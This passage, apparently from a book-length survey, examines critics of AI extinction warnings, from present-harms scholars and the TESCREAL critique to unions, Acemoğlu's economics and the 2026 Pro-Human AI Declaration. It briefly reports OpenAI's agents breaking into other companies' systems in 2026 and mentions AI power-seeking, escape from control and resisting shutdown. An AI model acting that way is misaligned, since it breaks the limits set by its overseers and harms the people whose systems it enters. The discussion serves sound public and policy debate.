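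Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. His example is "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's point that some subgoals help with almost any goal. In his summary, Field reports that 21% of respondents had heard of it. This conflicts with his detailed results, in which 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, which leaves 37% who knew at least a little about it. By either count, most respondents were unfamiliar with an idea on which Hinton's and Russell's warnings depend.

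Field concludes that people who want to explain AI safety should begin with its basic concepts. This assumes that knowledge produces concern, but a lack of concern may instead explain a lack of knowledge, since a researcher who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field took part. Their familiarity with the terms mainly reflects their work in the field.

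In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers about an argument much like Good's, that AI which does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance of such a leap within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 20%. Respondents also estimated how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Many researchers therefore accept that AI might improve itself very quickly, but fewer expect it to seek power, which Hinton and Bengio consider the main danger.

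Just over half of the respondents said that getting AI to do what people really want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Most did not think working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

Researchers were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% favoured the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of 2026, but the 2023 question covered all AI progress, while the later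 one covered only the most powerful models. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging could also want a halt to the race for superintelligence.

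## Critics who put present harms and social justice first

The researchers in these surveys mostly worried about harms that people can already observe. Many scholars who study such harms also argue that warnings about extinction make those harms harder to reduce. Four of them responded to the pause letter within days of its release, after finding their work in its footnotes.

### The reply to the pause letter

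The letter's citations on the risks of human-competitive AI included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), by Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. But the paper makes nearly the opposite argument, that a language model strings words together by statistical pattern, without reference to meaning, and that people are harmed partly because they mistake its fluent text for the work of a mind.

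On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, welcomed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves two years earlier. They thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They also wrote that the letter addressed none of three harms already under way:

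- companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale
- synthetic media that reproduce oppression and pollute public information
- a few people gathering power and deepening inequality.

That is true of the first harm. But the signers had asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda, and had objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". The four critics quoted that phrase with approval.

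These critics wanted regulation that enforces transparency instead of a pause. They argued that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should disclose their training data and model designs, be accountable for what their products produce, and stop exploiting workers. They also wanted people already affected by AI, such as migrants at automated borders and artists whose work companies have taken, to have a say.

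None of this depends on a forecast about superintelligence. Disclosure would even have helped the letter's organisers, because outsiders could then have worked out how much computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The statement combines several arguments that critics still tend to treat as one, though a reader can accept any of them and reject the rest. They concern the public's limited attention, the people responsible for AI, who gets to define the danger, and the ideas behind the warnings.

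### The competition for attention

Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In October 2023 she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Four researchers wrote in the magazine Noema that a vivid danger can crowd out duller ones, because people and institutions can attend to only a few things at once and take cues from one another about which things matter.

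Critics can cite Max Tegmark's answer to an interviewer who asked him in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter", as Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?*, a paper on race and AI safety research. An opinion piece in Undark predicted that action on extinction risk would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science departments, far less than the effort needed to repair the harm AI is doing to workers and the environment. If so, the warnings would use up little money, but they could still take up the time of ministers and journalists.

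The argument returned after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown within a week. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion article in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Whatever the executives believed, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" not to address known harms. Its convenience does not show that it distracted the public. Eight weeks after Coxon's posts, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026).

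Branko Marcetic made a more careful case ten days after Lennard, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). He thinks that people should worry about rogue agents and superintelligence, but that the dispute over them is largely beside the point because flawed AI is already dangerous. His main example comes from CNN. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at an American special operations command used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. Military planes had already taken off for an armed boarding when officials checked the report and called the operation off.

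Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten humanity's survival. His example therefore illustrates both a present harm and how an ordinary error could create an existential risk without superintelligence. Even someone who cares only about extinction would have good reason to want such errors fixed. The example is weaker evidence that warnings about superintelligence distracted anyone, because CNN traced the incident to young analysts' trust in the technology and the Pentagon's haste to adopt it.

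The usual reply is that concern about one danger of a technology can draw attention to its other dangers rather than away from them. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms*, a forum post from late 2023, compared both possibilities with events since the spring. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini herself called the order "quite comprehensive". The British summit that autumn fits the critics' account better, since three of its four round tables on risks dealt with topics related to extreme risk.

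Funding had not stopped either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. The author also compared internet searches for 14 critics, organisations and present harms with searches about existential risk. For ten of the 14, the estimated effect of interest in existential risk was indistinguishable from zero. It was negative for copyright and AI ethics, and positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. The author admits that the statistical model behind these estimates is inaccurate, and foundations can take months to approve a grant, so this evidence rules out only a large and immediate loss. Researchers have since tested the distraction claim in experiments.

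### Machines and the people behind them

Some critics argued that describing AI as a powerful or sentient machine distracts the public from the people responsible for it. Gebru and colleagues argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" lead the public to blame the machine, when accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is part of a concerted effort to hide what is going on, including the industry's reliance on poorly paid workers. The Nation more bluntly called the industry itself the real threat.

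Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, developed the argument in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cite harms such as wrongful arrests, fake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, because users supply the meaning. They also accuse people who fear a machine takeover of relying on "junk science" from companies that keep their data secret. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* argues that those who promise an AI paradise and those who fear an AI apocalypse both overrate the machines.

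An air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children early in 2026, and it shows why critics insist on naming the people responsible. According to Marcetic, staff of the American military's Central Command had used Maven, a system from the company Palantir, to cut target selection from hours to minutes, and had assumed that it would catch any errors in their intelligence. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

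Every cause in those reports is something people did or failed to do. Yet Marcetic writes that AI was "directly responsible" for innocent deaths in military operations. A critic of the industry can evidently shift blame from people to AI as easily as someone who fears superintelligence can.

Many of the warnings do name who is responsible. The pause letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), addressed "all AI labs" and governments, and Coxon accused two companies by name. The criticism applies better to the 22-word extinction statement, which named nobody.

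People who hold AI builders responsible can also fear a loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, OpenAI was responsible, as a zoo is for an escaped tiger. But a liability rule does not help anyone stop an agent that its owner cannot stop.

Hanna and Bender's essay rests partly on the premise that language models cannot reason, which has not held up. They also complained that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data. Their complaint about secrecy was fair, but AI systems have since found new proofs, which no training data can have contained. Hanna and Bender would now need a different argument to dismiss powerful machines as a "fantasy". The harms they listed, such as wrongful arrest, remain even if AI can do mathematics.

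### Who defines the danger

Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist, said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan. Elites are unlikely to suffer from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first", according to a critic quoted in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023).

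Silva and Oduro's argument about thresholds is stronger than one about motives alone, because a comfortable person can still be right about a danger. They argue that if experts count a harm as catastrophic only when it could strike all of humanity, nothing that happens to Black people alone can qualify, however severe it is. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who told Rolling Stone, when asked about the risks Gebru had described, that he thought digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton was comparing how many people each danger could affect. Silva and Oduro reply that deciding what counts as a threat to "humanity" involves deciding whose suffering matters most.

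They find the same threshold in the safety policies of AI companies. Most of these policies require a company to act when a model could help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape control, but not when it systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. Nvidia's and Cohere's policies are exceptions because they cover discrimination.

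The harms are well documented. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, more often chose the death penalty for them. Training the models to avoid openly racist statements did not remove this prejudice but made it harder to notice, because a check for offensive language alone would miss it.

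To measure what researchers study, Silva and Oduro had language models sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook papers on ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none focused on it. About 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

The count of eight is less striking than it looks, because each paper could belong to only one class and the definitions put discrimination under ethics. The models would therefore almost automatically classify a paper mainly about racial bias as ethics. The models also saw only titles and abstracts. The gap in the companies' policies is more persuasive, because the companies wrote those policies themselves.

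Privileged Westerners are not the only people who fear extreme risk from AI. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers who had studied in Asia were more worried than other respondents. This does not answer the complaint about who makes decisions, because Asian computer scientists are no more likely than American ones to speak for people denied a loan by an algorithm.

### The TESCREAL critique

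The harshest criticism concerns the ideas behind the warnings. In "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person. Émile Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. The two trace the goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defines them roughly as follows:

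| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better |
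| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, whose followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

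An idea's origins do not show what its current followers believe. The critique is stronger where it concerns their reasoning. Nick Bostrom's calculations about future lives imply that a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh a great deal of present suffering. Torres asks what would be "off the table" for people who believe they are protecting a future paradise. Some prominent researchers do hold views that would alarm most of the public. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that people "should not resist succession" by AI, and told Jacobin for its 2024 article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that biological extinction is "not the point". But the people who signed the extinction statement wanted to prevent that outcome.

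Ozy Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders notice shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, yet both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. The 2024 paper is more cautious. The organisation Globaia notes in its summary of the paper that not everyone in these movements holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to those views.

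Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, and a simple calculation supports this for most of the people in this history. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million gets 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than roads cause in a year, and would have to count people not yet born to make AI a top priority. Hubinger and Hinton therefore hardly need longtermism to justify their concern.

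*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) extends the critique to people who want to speed AI up. It argues that companies and investors use uncertain futures and longtermist ethics to justify sacrifices in the present, and quotes Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder". But he was referring to deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics, which happen to people now. One can reach his conclusion, or Hubinger's, without any theory about the distant future.

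Some objections to the critique come from the left. James Hughes, who heads the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh regard it as a kind of conspiracy theory that lumps together very different philosophies. They want a left-wing vision of advanced technology instead, and were still contesting the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence also counts against the critique, because its signatories include an evangelical leader and an adviser to the pope, who are unlikely to be transhumanists.

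### People who reject the choice

Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to give up on AGI and work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. According to Brennan, Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. People who fear extinction make similar demands, but for different reasons.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson tried to bring the two sets of reasons together in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article in Science in 2023. Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They observed that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current products. They did not dismiss the dangers of advanced AI, but argued that purely technical research cannot limit either present or future dangers. They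 thought only a "sociotechnical" approach could, because it studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Engineers would then have to ask who gives a model its instructions as well as whether it obeys them.

That November, Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that brought together safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI (2024), one of the hosts. Another host, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, notes in its account that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that people in the two fields want many of the same outcomes, despite past conflicts over priorities.

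Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different problems and need different names. He suspected that specialists in bias wanted to broaden the term "AI safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also preferred precise terms. Nelson answered that academics and company trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that the British government had recently tried to narrow it.

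Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society called "AI safety" a siren song in the title of his 2023 article on a speech by Vice President Kamala Harris. Harris had included harm to individuals and communities among the risks, but Chen thought her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes treating every effort to prevent harm from AI as safety work and judging each on its merits, without drawing an arbitrary line between bias and catastrophe. This settles what the word "safety" covers, but officials still have the harder task of comparing efforts to prevent bias, whose victims can be counted, with efforts to prevent a catastrophe whose probability experts cannot agree on.

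Other critics accept the danger of catastrophe but blame it on who controls the technology, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would obey its owner. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that the leading companies present catastrophic risk mainly as a problem of technical alignment. He thinks this is convenient for them because the solution they offer could give them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions.

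In September 2026, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, published in Current Affairs, took a similar position. It holds that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, whether or not extinction is among them, and asks why society lets "ruthless private companies" shape the human future. This argument is hard for the companies to answer because it accepts what their own executives say. Unlike Lennard's argument, it does not depend on showing that the warnings distract anyone.

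Coxon had reached much the same conclusion from inside the industry. According to a journalist who discussed his resignation on PBS NewsHour, Coxon thought no private company could develop such AI safely under the pressure of competition. Private ownership accounts for only part of that pressure, because a state laboratory, though free of shareholders, would have the same reason to fear falling behind a rival country.

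## Critics who put work and economic power first

Jacob Coxon objected that competition makes private companies careless. Trade unions, data workers and some economists object on different grounds: who owns AI, who profits from it and who bargains over its use. Their objection would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Suppose an insurer buys software that does the work of half its clerks and never makes a mistake. The managers can correct the software or switch it off, so it would not worry someone who fears a loss of control. The clerks still lose their jobs. A union contract, a labour law or a share in the gains would help them, but safety engineers cannot supply any of these.

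### What workers and their allies have demanded

On 30 October 2023, two days before the British government's AI Safety Summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress coordinated it with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signers included the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), European and international union confederations, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute.

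They called the summit "a closed door event" that focused on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Meanwhile, they wrote, employers were already using algorithms to fire people, and a few companies were squeezing out artists and small businesses. They wanted the communities most exposed to AI's harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and afterwards, but proposed no particular law. They did not deny that AI might become more dangerous, and argued that solving present problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

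The TUC's unions have 5.5 million members, so its signature carries more political weight than a professor's. But the signature shows only what union officials decided, and it would take a survey to find out what the members think. The signers are most reliable on their main complaint, that the government had not invited them, because they knew this firsthand.

Seven months later, 97 data workers in Nairobi wrote to President Biden. Companies pay data workers to label, filter or rate the material used to train AI systems, and many of the signers also moderated social media. Foxglove's *Open letter to President Biden from tech workers in Kenya* (2024) is dated 22 May, shortly before Kenya's president made a state visit to Washington. Foxglove, a British group that campaigns through the courts, says in *We need jobs* that it coordinated the letter because it feared technology companies would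 tilt a planned trade deal in their own favour.

The workers wrote that they watched murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day, and that many of them earned less than $2 an hour. Many had post-traumatic stress disorder. When Facebook's moderators in Kenya tried to form a union, according to the letter, the entire workforce lost its jobs. They had four demands:

1. American negotiators should consult workers in the industry and publish drafts of any trade agreement.
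2. The agreement should forbid union busting, with penalties for companies that break the rules.
3. American courts should be able to hold technology companies to account for abuses abroad.
4. The negotiators should respect Kenya's constitution and sovereignty.

The data workers wanted more technology jobs, "but not jobs at any cost", and did not ask anyone to slow AI down. A long pause in training new models would probably have reduced the demand for their labour. Twenty-five of the 97 withheld their names, as did some of the OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* two weeks later. A letter from 97 volunteers cannot show how common such conditions are, but outsiders can check much of what they reported against payslips and court records. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes Kenyan workers who are still underpaid and now organise through a Data Labelers Association. One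 spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then worked a second job sexting with lonely customers as the human behind an AI sex bot.

In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute turn such complaints into a general theory of the industry. They urge readers to stop debating whether ChatGPT is useful and to ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. They trace that power to the discovery, around 2012, that models improve greatly when developers simply use more data and computation. The largest technology companies owned both, so newer companies depend on them, as OpenAI has depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The owners of AI then sell it to employers, banks and governments, who use it on people with no way to contest its decisions.

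*Artificial Power* contains a five-point plan:

- Campaigners should show how the industry works against ordinary people's interests, for example through data centres and wages set by algorithms.
- Workers should organise, which Brennan and colleagues call "the clearest path" to protection. They want unions to influence the whole direction of AI as well as its use in each workplace.
- Governments should adopt a "zero trust" policy, with firm bans on the most harmful uses and no reliance on companies to evaluate themselves.
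- Specialists in different parts of the industry, from chips to privacy, should work together.
- The public should invest in innovation that does not have AI at its centre.

Parts of the report are out of date. In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues saw no profitable uses of AI "even on the horizon" and stressed that AI failed at basic tasks, but by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. They also wrote that their case holds whether or not the technology works. It is stronger if the technology works, because an employer who can do without his staff has more power over them than one who only claims he can.

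In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched a People's AI Action Plan, days before President Trump was due to publish his own. The AI Now Institute lists the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild of America East and Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute among the plan's members. The members demanded that technology and oil lobbyists stop writing the rules, and that teachers, workers, health-care staff and parents decide whether and where institutions use AI. The plan set goals such as stable jobs and affordable energy but left policies to the members' separate campaigns. Its organisers gave up detail to gain signatures, as did the organisers of the short statements about extinction.

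### Acemoğlu and Johnson on the direction of technology

Daron Acemoğlu and Simon Johnson, MIT economists who shared the 2024 Nobel prize with James Robinson, provide the economic theory behind many of these demands. In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), they dispute the belief that new machines automatically raise wages by making workers more productive. Employers deciding whether to hire consider how much one more worker would add to output, and that amount can stay the same or fall even when average output per worker rises sharply.

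Acemoğlu and Johnson want developers to build more tools that help people do their work or give them new tasks. For example, ten people at a call centre might answer 1,000 calls a day, 100 each. If the owner buys a chatbot that handles 800 of the calls, two people can answer the rest. Output per worker rises from 100 calls to 500, but a third worker would be worth nothing to the owner. If the owner instead buys software that finds a customer's records at once, each person can answer 150 calls. An additional worker is then worth 50% more than before, and the owner has a reason to hire if customers want more help.

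Owners may keep the gains from new technology unless they have to compete for staff or face a union. Acemoğlu and Johnson point out that better mills and ploughs in medieval Europe mostly enriched landowners and the Church, and that British workers' real wages hardly rose during the first decades of industrialisation. Wages grew later, when new industries needed more workers and workers had won the right to organise and vote.

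Acemoğlu and Johnson conclude that society chooses the direction of technology, and that the choice usually reflects the interests of those with the power to make it. Taxes also influence the choice. Acemoğlu and Johnson put American taxes on labour at more than 25% and on equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a worker who costs $100 before tax costs $125 after it, while a machine that costs $110 before tax costs $115.50. The employer buys the machine, although the worker is cheaper before tax. They propose evening out these taxes, strengthening unions, breaking up the largest technology companies and subsidising research into tools that help workers.

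The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, but the pause it requested applied only to training models more powerful than GPT-4. Employers could have gone on replacing staff with GPT-4, and after six months the same AI companies would have resumed work in the same direction.

Economists can still make a case for going slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoğlu and Todd Lensman model a technology that may do irreversible damage. People can learn how much only by waiting, so the best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be best to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. The argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. But the model is about how fast industries adopt a technology, so it supports limits on use in banks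 and hospitals more directly than limits on research.

The theory does not account for the superintelligence that the warnings describe. Acemoğlu and Johnson's preferred tools depend on people remaining better than machines at something useful. If companies build AI that outperforms everyone at essentially every task, there may be little useful work left for those tools to help people do. Anyone who accepts their argument therefore has an economic reason to oppose even safe superintelligence.

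### Jobs and income in 2026

Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that employers have already cited AI in laying off tens of thousands of workers. Mills Rodrigo leaves open whether AI can do those workers' jobs, and adds that employers have begun to use it to justify cutting labour costs. An employer that hired too many people may prefer to blame a new technology, so the number of layoffs attributed to AI can exceed the number it caused. The figure also omits people whom companies never hired because AI does the work.

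White-collar hiring had also slowed by early 2023, when GPT-4 was new and few companies could have replaced clerks with it. Many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. AI may explain more of the later slowdown than of its start, but employers' explanations are not enough to separate AI's effect from the other causes.

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of American national income. The critics' account implies that AI will reduce this share, but a smaller share does not necessarily mean lower pay. If national income grows from 100 to 110 and pay grows from 50 to 53, employees earn 6% more even though their share falls from 50% to about 48%. The share was also falling long before chatbots existed, and it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed.

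If AI replaces workers on a large scale, output per hour should rise unusually fast. Acemoğlu expected a small effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over tasks worth 4.6% of the economy and save 14.4% of their cost, raising productivity by about 0.7% in total. He based these figures on the tools of 2023, and AI agents can now do far more, so 4.6% is probably much too low.

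Conor Lynch argues in *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* (*In These Times*, December 2026) that the AI industry is already a disaster for workers, whether it booms or collapses. That is easy to believe of the Nairobi moderators, but the layoff figures are weaker evidence that it is true of American office workers as a whole, because they rely on the reasons employers chose to give.

### The unions after *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon

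Hsu and Martin (2026) reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that American unions were still working out their position on AI. The article appeared on 7 September 2026, six weeks after *Pacing the Frontier* and the day before Coxon resigned. In the following weeks, union leaders talked mainly about jobs. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, called AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), a Swedish analysis of the midterm campaign. Her federation was asking state legislatures to restrict surveillance of workers and forbid health-care decisions without human oversight. The Teamsters, who represent drivers, wanted a human "safety operator" in every self-driving truck and taxi. The vehicles' manufacturers answer that human drivers kill too many people.

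Randi Weingarten, the president of the AFT, comes much closer to Coxon. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity are "no longer the stuff of science fiction". The 2023 letter to Sunak, whose signers included the federation her union belongs to, had called such risks speculative. The AFT is also working with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. The partnership gives the union some influence over classroom AI and a reason not to break with the companies.

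Building workers have a larger stake in the industry's growth. Mills Rodrigo reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Electricians in Northern Virginia have taken on hundreds of apprentices. Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March, and that by October the electricians' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums on data centres. The president of an office workers' union, whose members are more likely to lose their jobs to AI, replied in *The Guardian* that labour must unite against the data centres.

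Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March to stop data centre construction until federal safeguards exist. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants support it. Weingarten appeared with Sanders when he presented such a bill but does not support a national moratorium. The bill would also slow frontier AI companies, which need data centres to train their models. Inspectors can find a building site more easily than a forbidden training run. The bill would not affect chips already in operation or data centres abroad.

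These divisions make it hard to say what "labour" thinks of the warnings. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo, told Bomey that "there is no single voice for labor". An electrician and a call-centre worker can reach opposite conclusions about AI even if both correctly judge how it affects their own income.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some unions had joined campaigners against superintelligence before the events of that summer. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published on 4 March 2026, has 33 principles. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition wrote it at several workshops and met in New Orleans in January to ratify it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it alongside ControlAI, Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute, three groups that campaign on extinction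 risk. Individual endorsers include Acemoğlu, the labour economist David Autor and Yoshua Bengio.

The table sorts the main provisions by the agenda they serve:

| Part | Extreme risks | Work and economic power |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it; off-switches; no systems that copy or improve themselves or resist shutdown | People choose whether to delegate decisions to AI |
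| Avoiding concentration of power | No irreversible limits on humanity's future | No monopolies; broadly shared prosperity; no bailouts; democratic support for AI's role in transforming work |
| Protecting the human experience | None; most provisions protect children and users of chatbots | Labels on AI-made material that people could mistake for human work |
| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI | People can delete their personal data from training sets |
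| Responsibility of companies | Independent safety standards; criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm | Employers cannot blame AI to escape liability; no undue influence over the rules |

The campaigners against superintelligence won the most specific provisions. The provision on superintelligence repeats the demand in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, now with union support. The ban on self-improving systems resembles the red line that Chinese and Western scientists set in Beijing in 2024. It could affect automated AI research if courts interpret it broadly.

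In return, these campaigners left out their best-known argument, that AI could cause human extinction. The declaration contains neither "extinction" nor "existential". The institute's preamble warns instead of a "race to replace" people in most jobs and of power gathering in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". Max Tegmark, who helped to coordinate the project, used the same phrase when he presented it, Dawn reported. A union leader can defend this text to members who don't know Nick Bostrom's arguments about existential risk.

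The unions got work and wealth into the same document as superintelligence, but gave up nearly all the means of getting what they want. Under the principle on shared prosperity, AI's benefits should be "shared broadly", but the principle does not specify wages, taxes or ownership. The declaration includes no right to strike or to bargain over AI, no protection from dismissal and nothing about data workers. By contrast, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a policy brief produced with the same AFL-CIO Tech Institute, starts from the position that workers need "countervailing power" when employers introduce AI. Stronger bargaining rights would probably have driven away some of the coalition's conservatives, who include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

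Critics concerned with discrimination and the environment gained even less, since the declaration mentions neither racial bias nor data centres. The AI Now Institute, the DAIR Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League joined the People's AI Action Plan, but none of them endorsed the declaration. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, endorsed it, as did Public Citizen and the AFT, which had both joined the People's plan.

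The declaration partly answers the charge that people who fear superintelligence belong to a transhumanist movement, because its preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Michael Toscano, one of its conservative endorsers, accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project", which is close to what Gebru and Torres had argued from the left.

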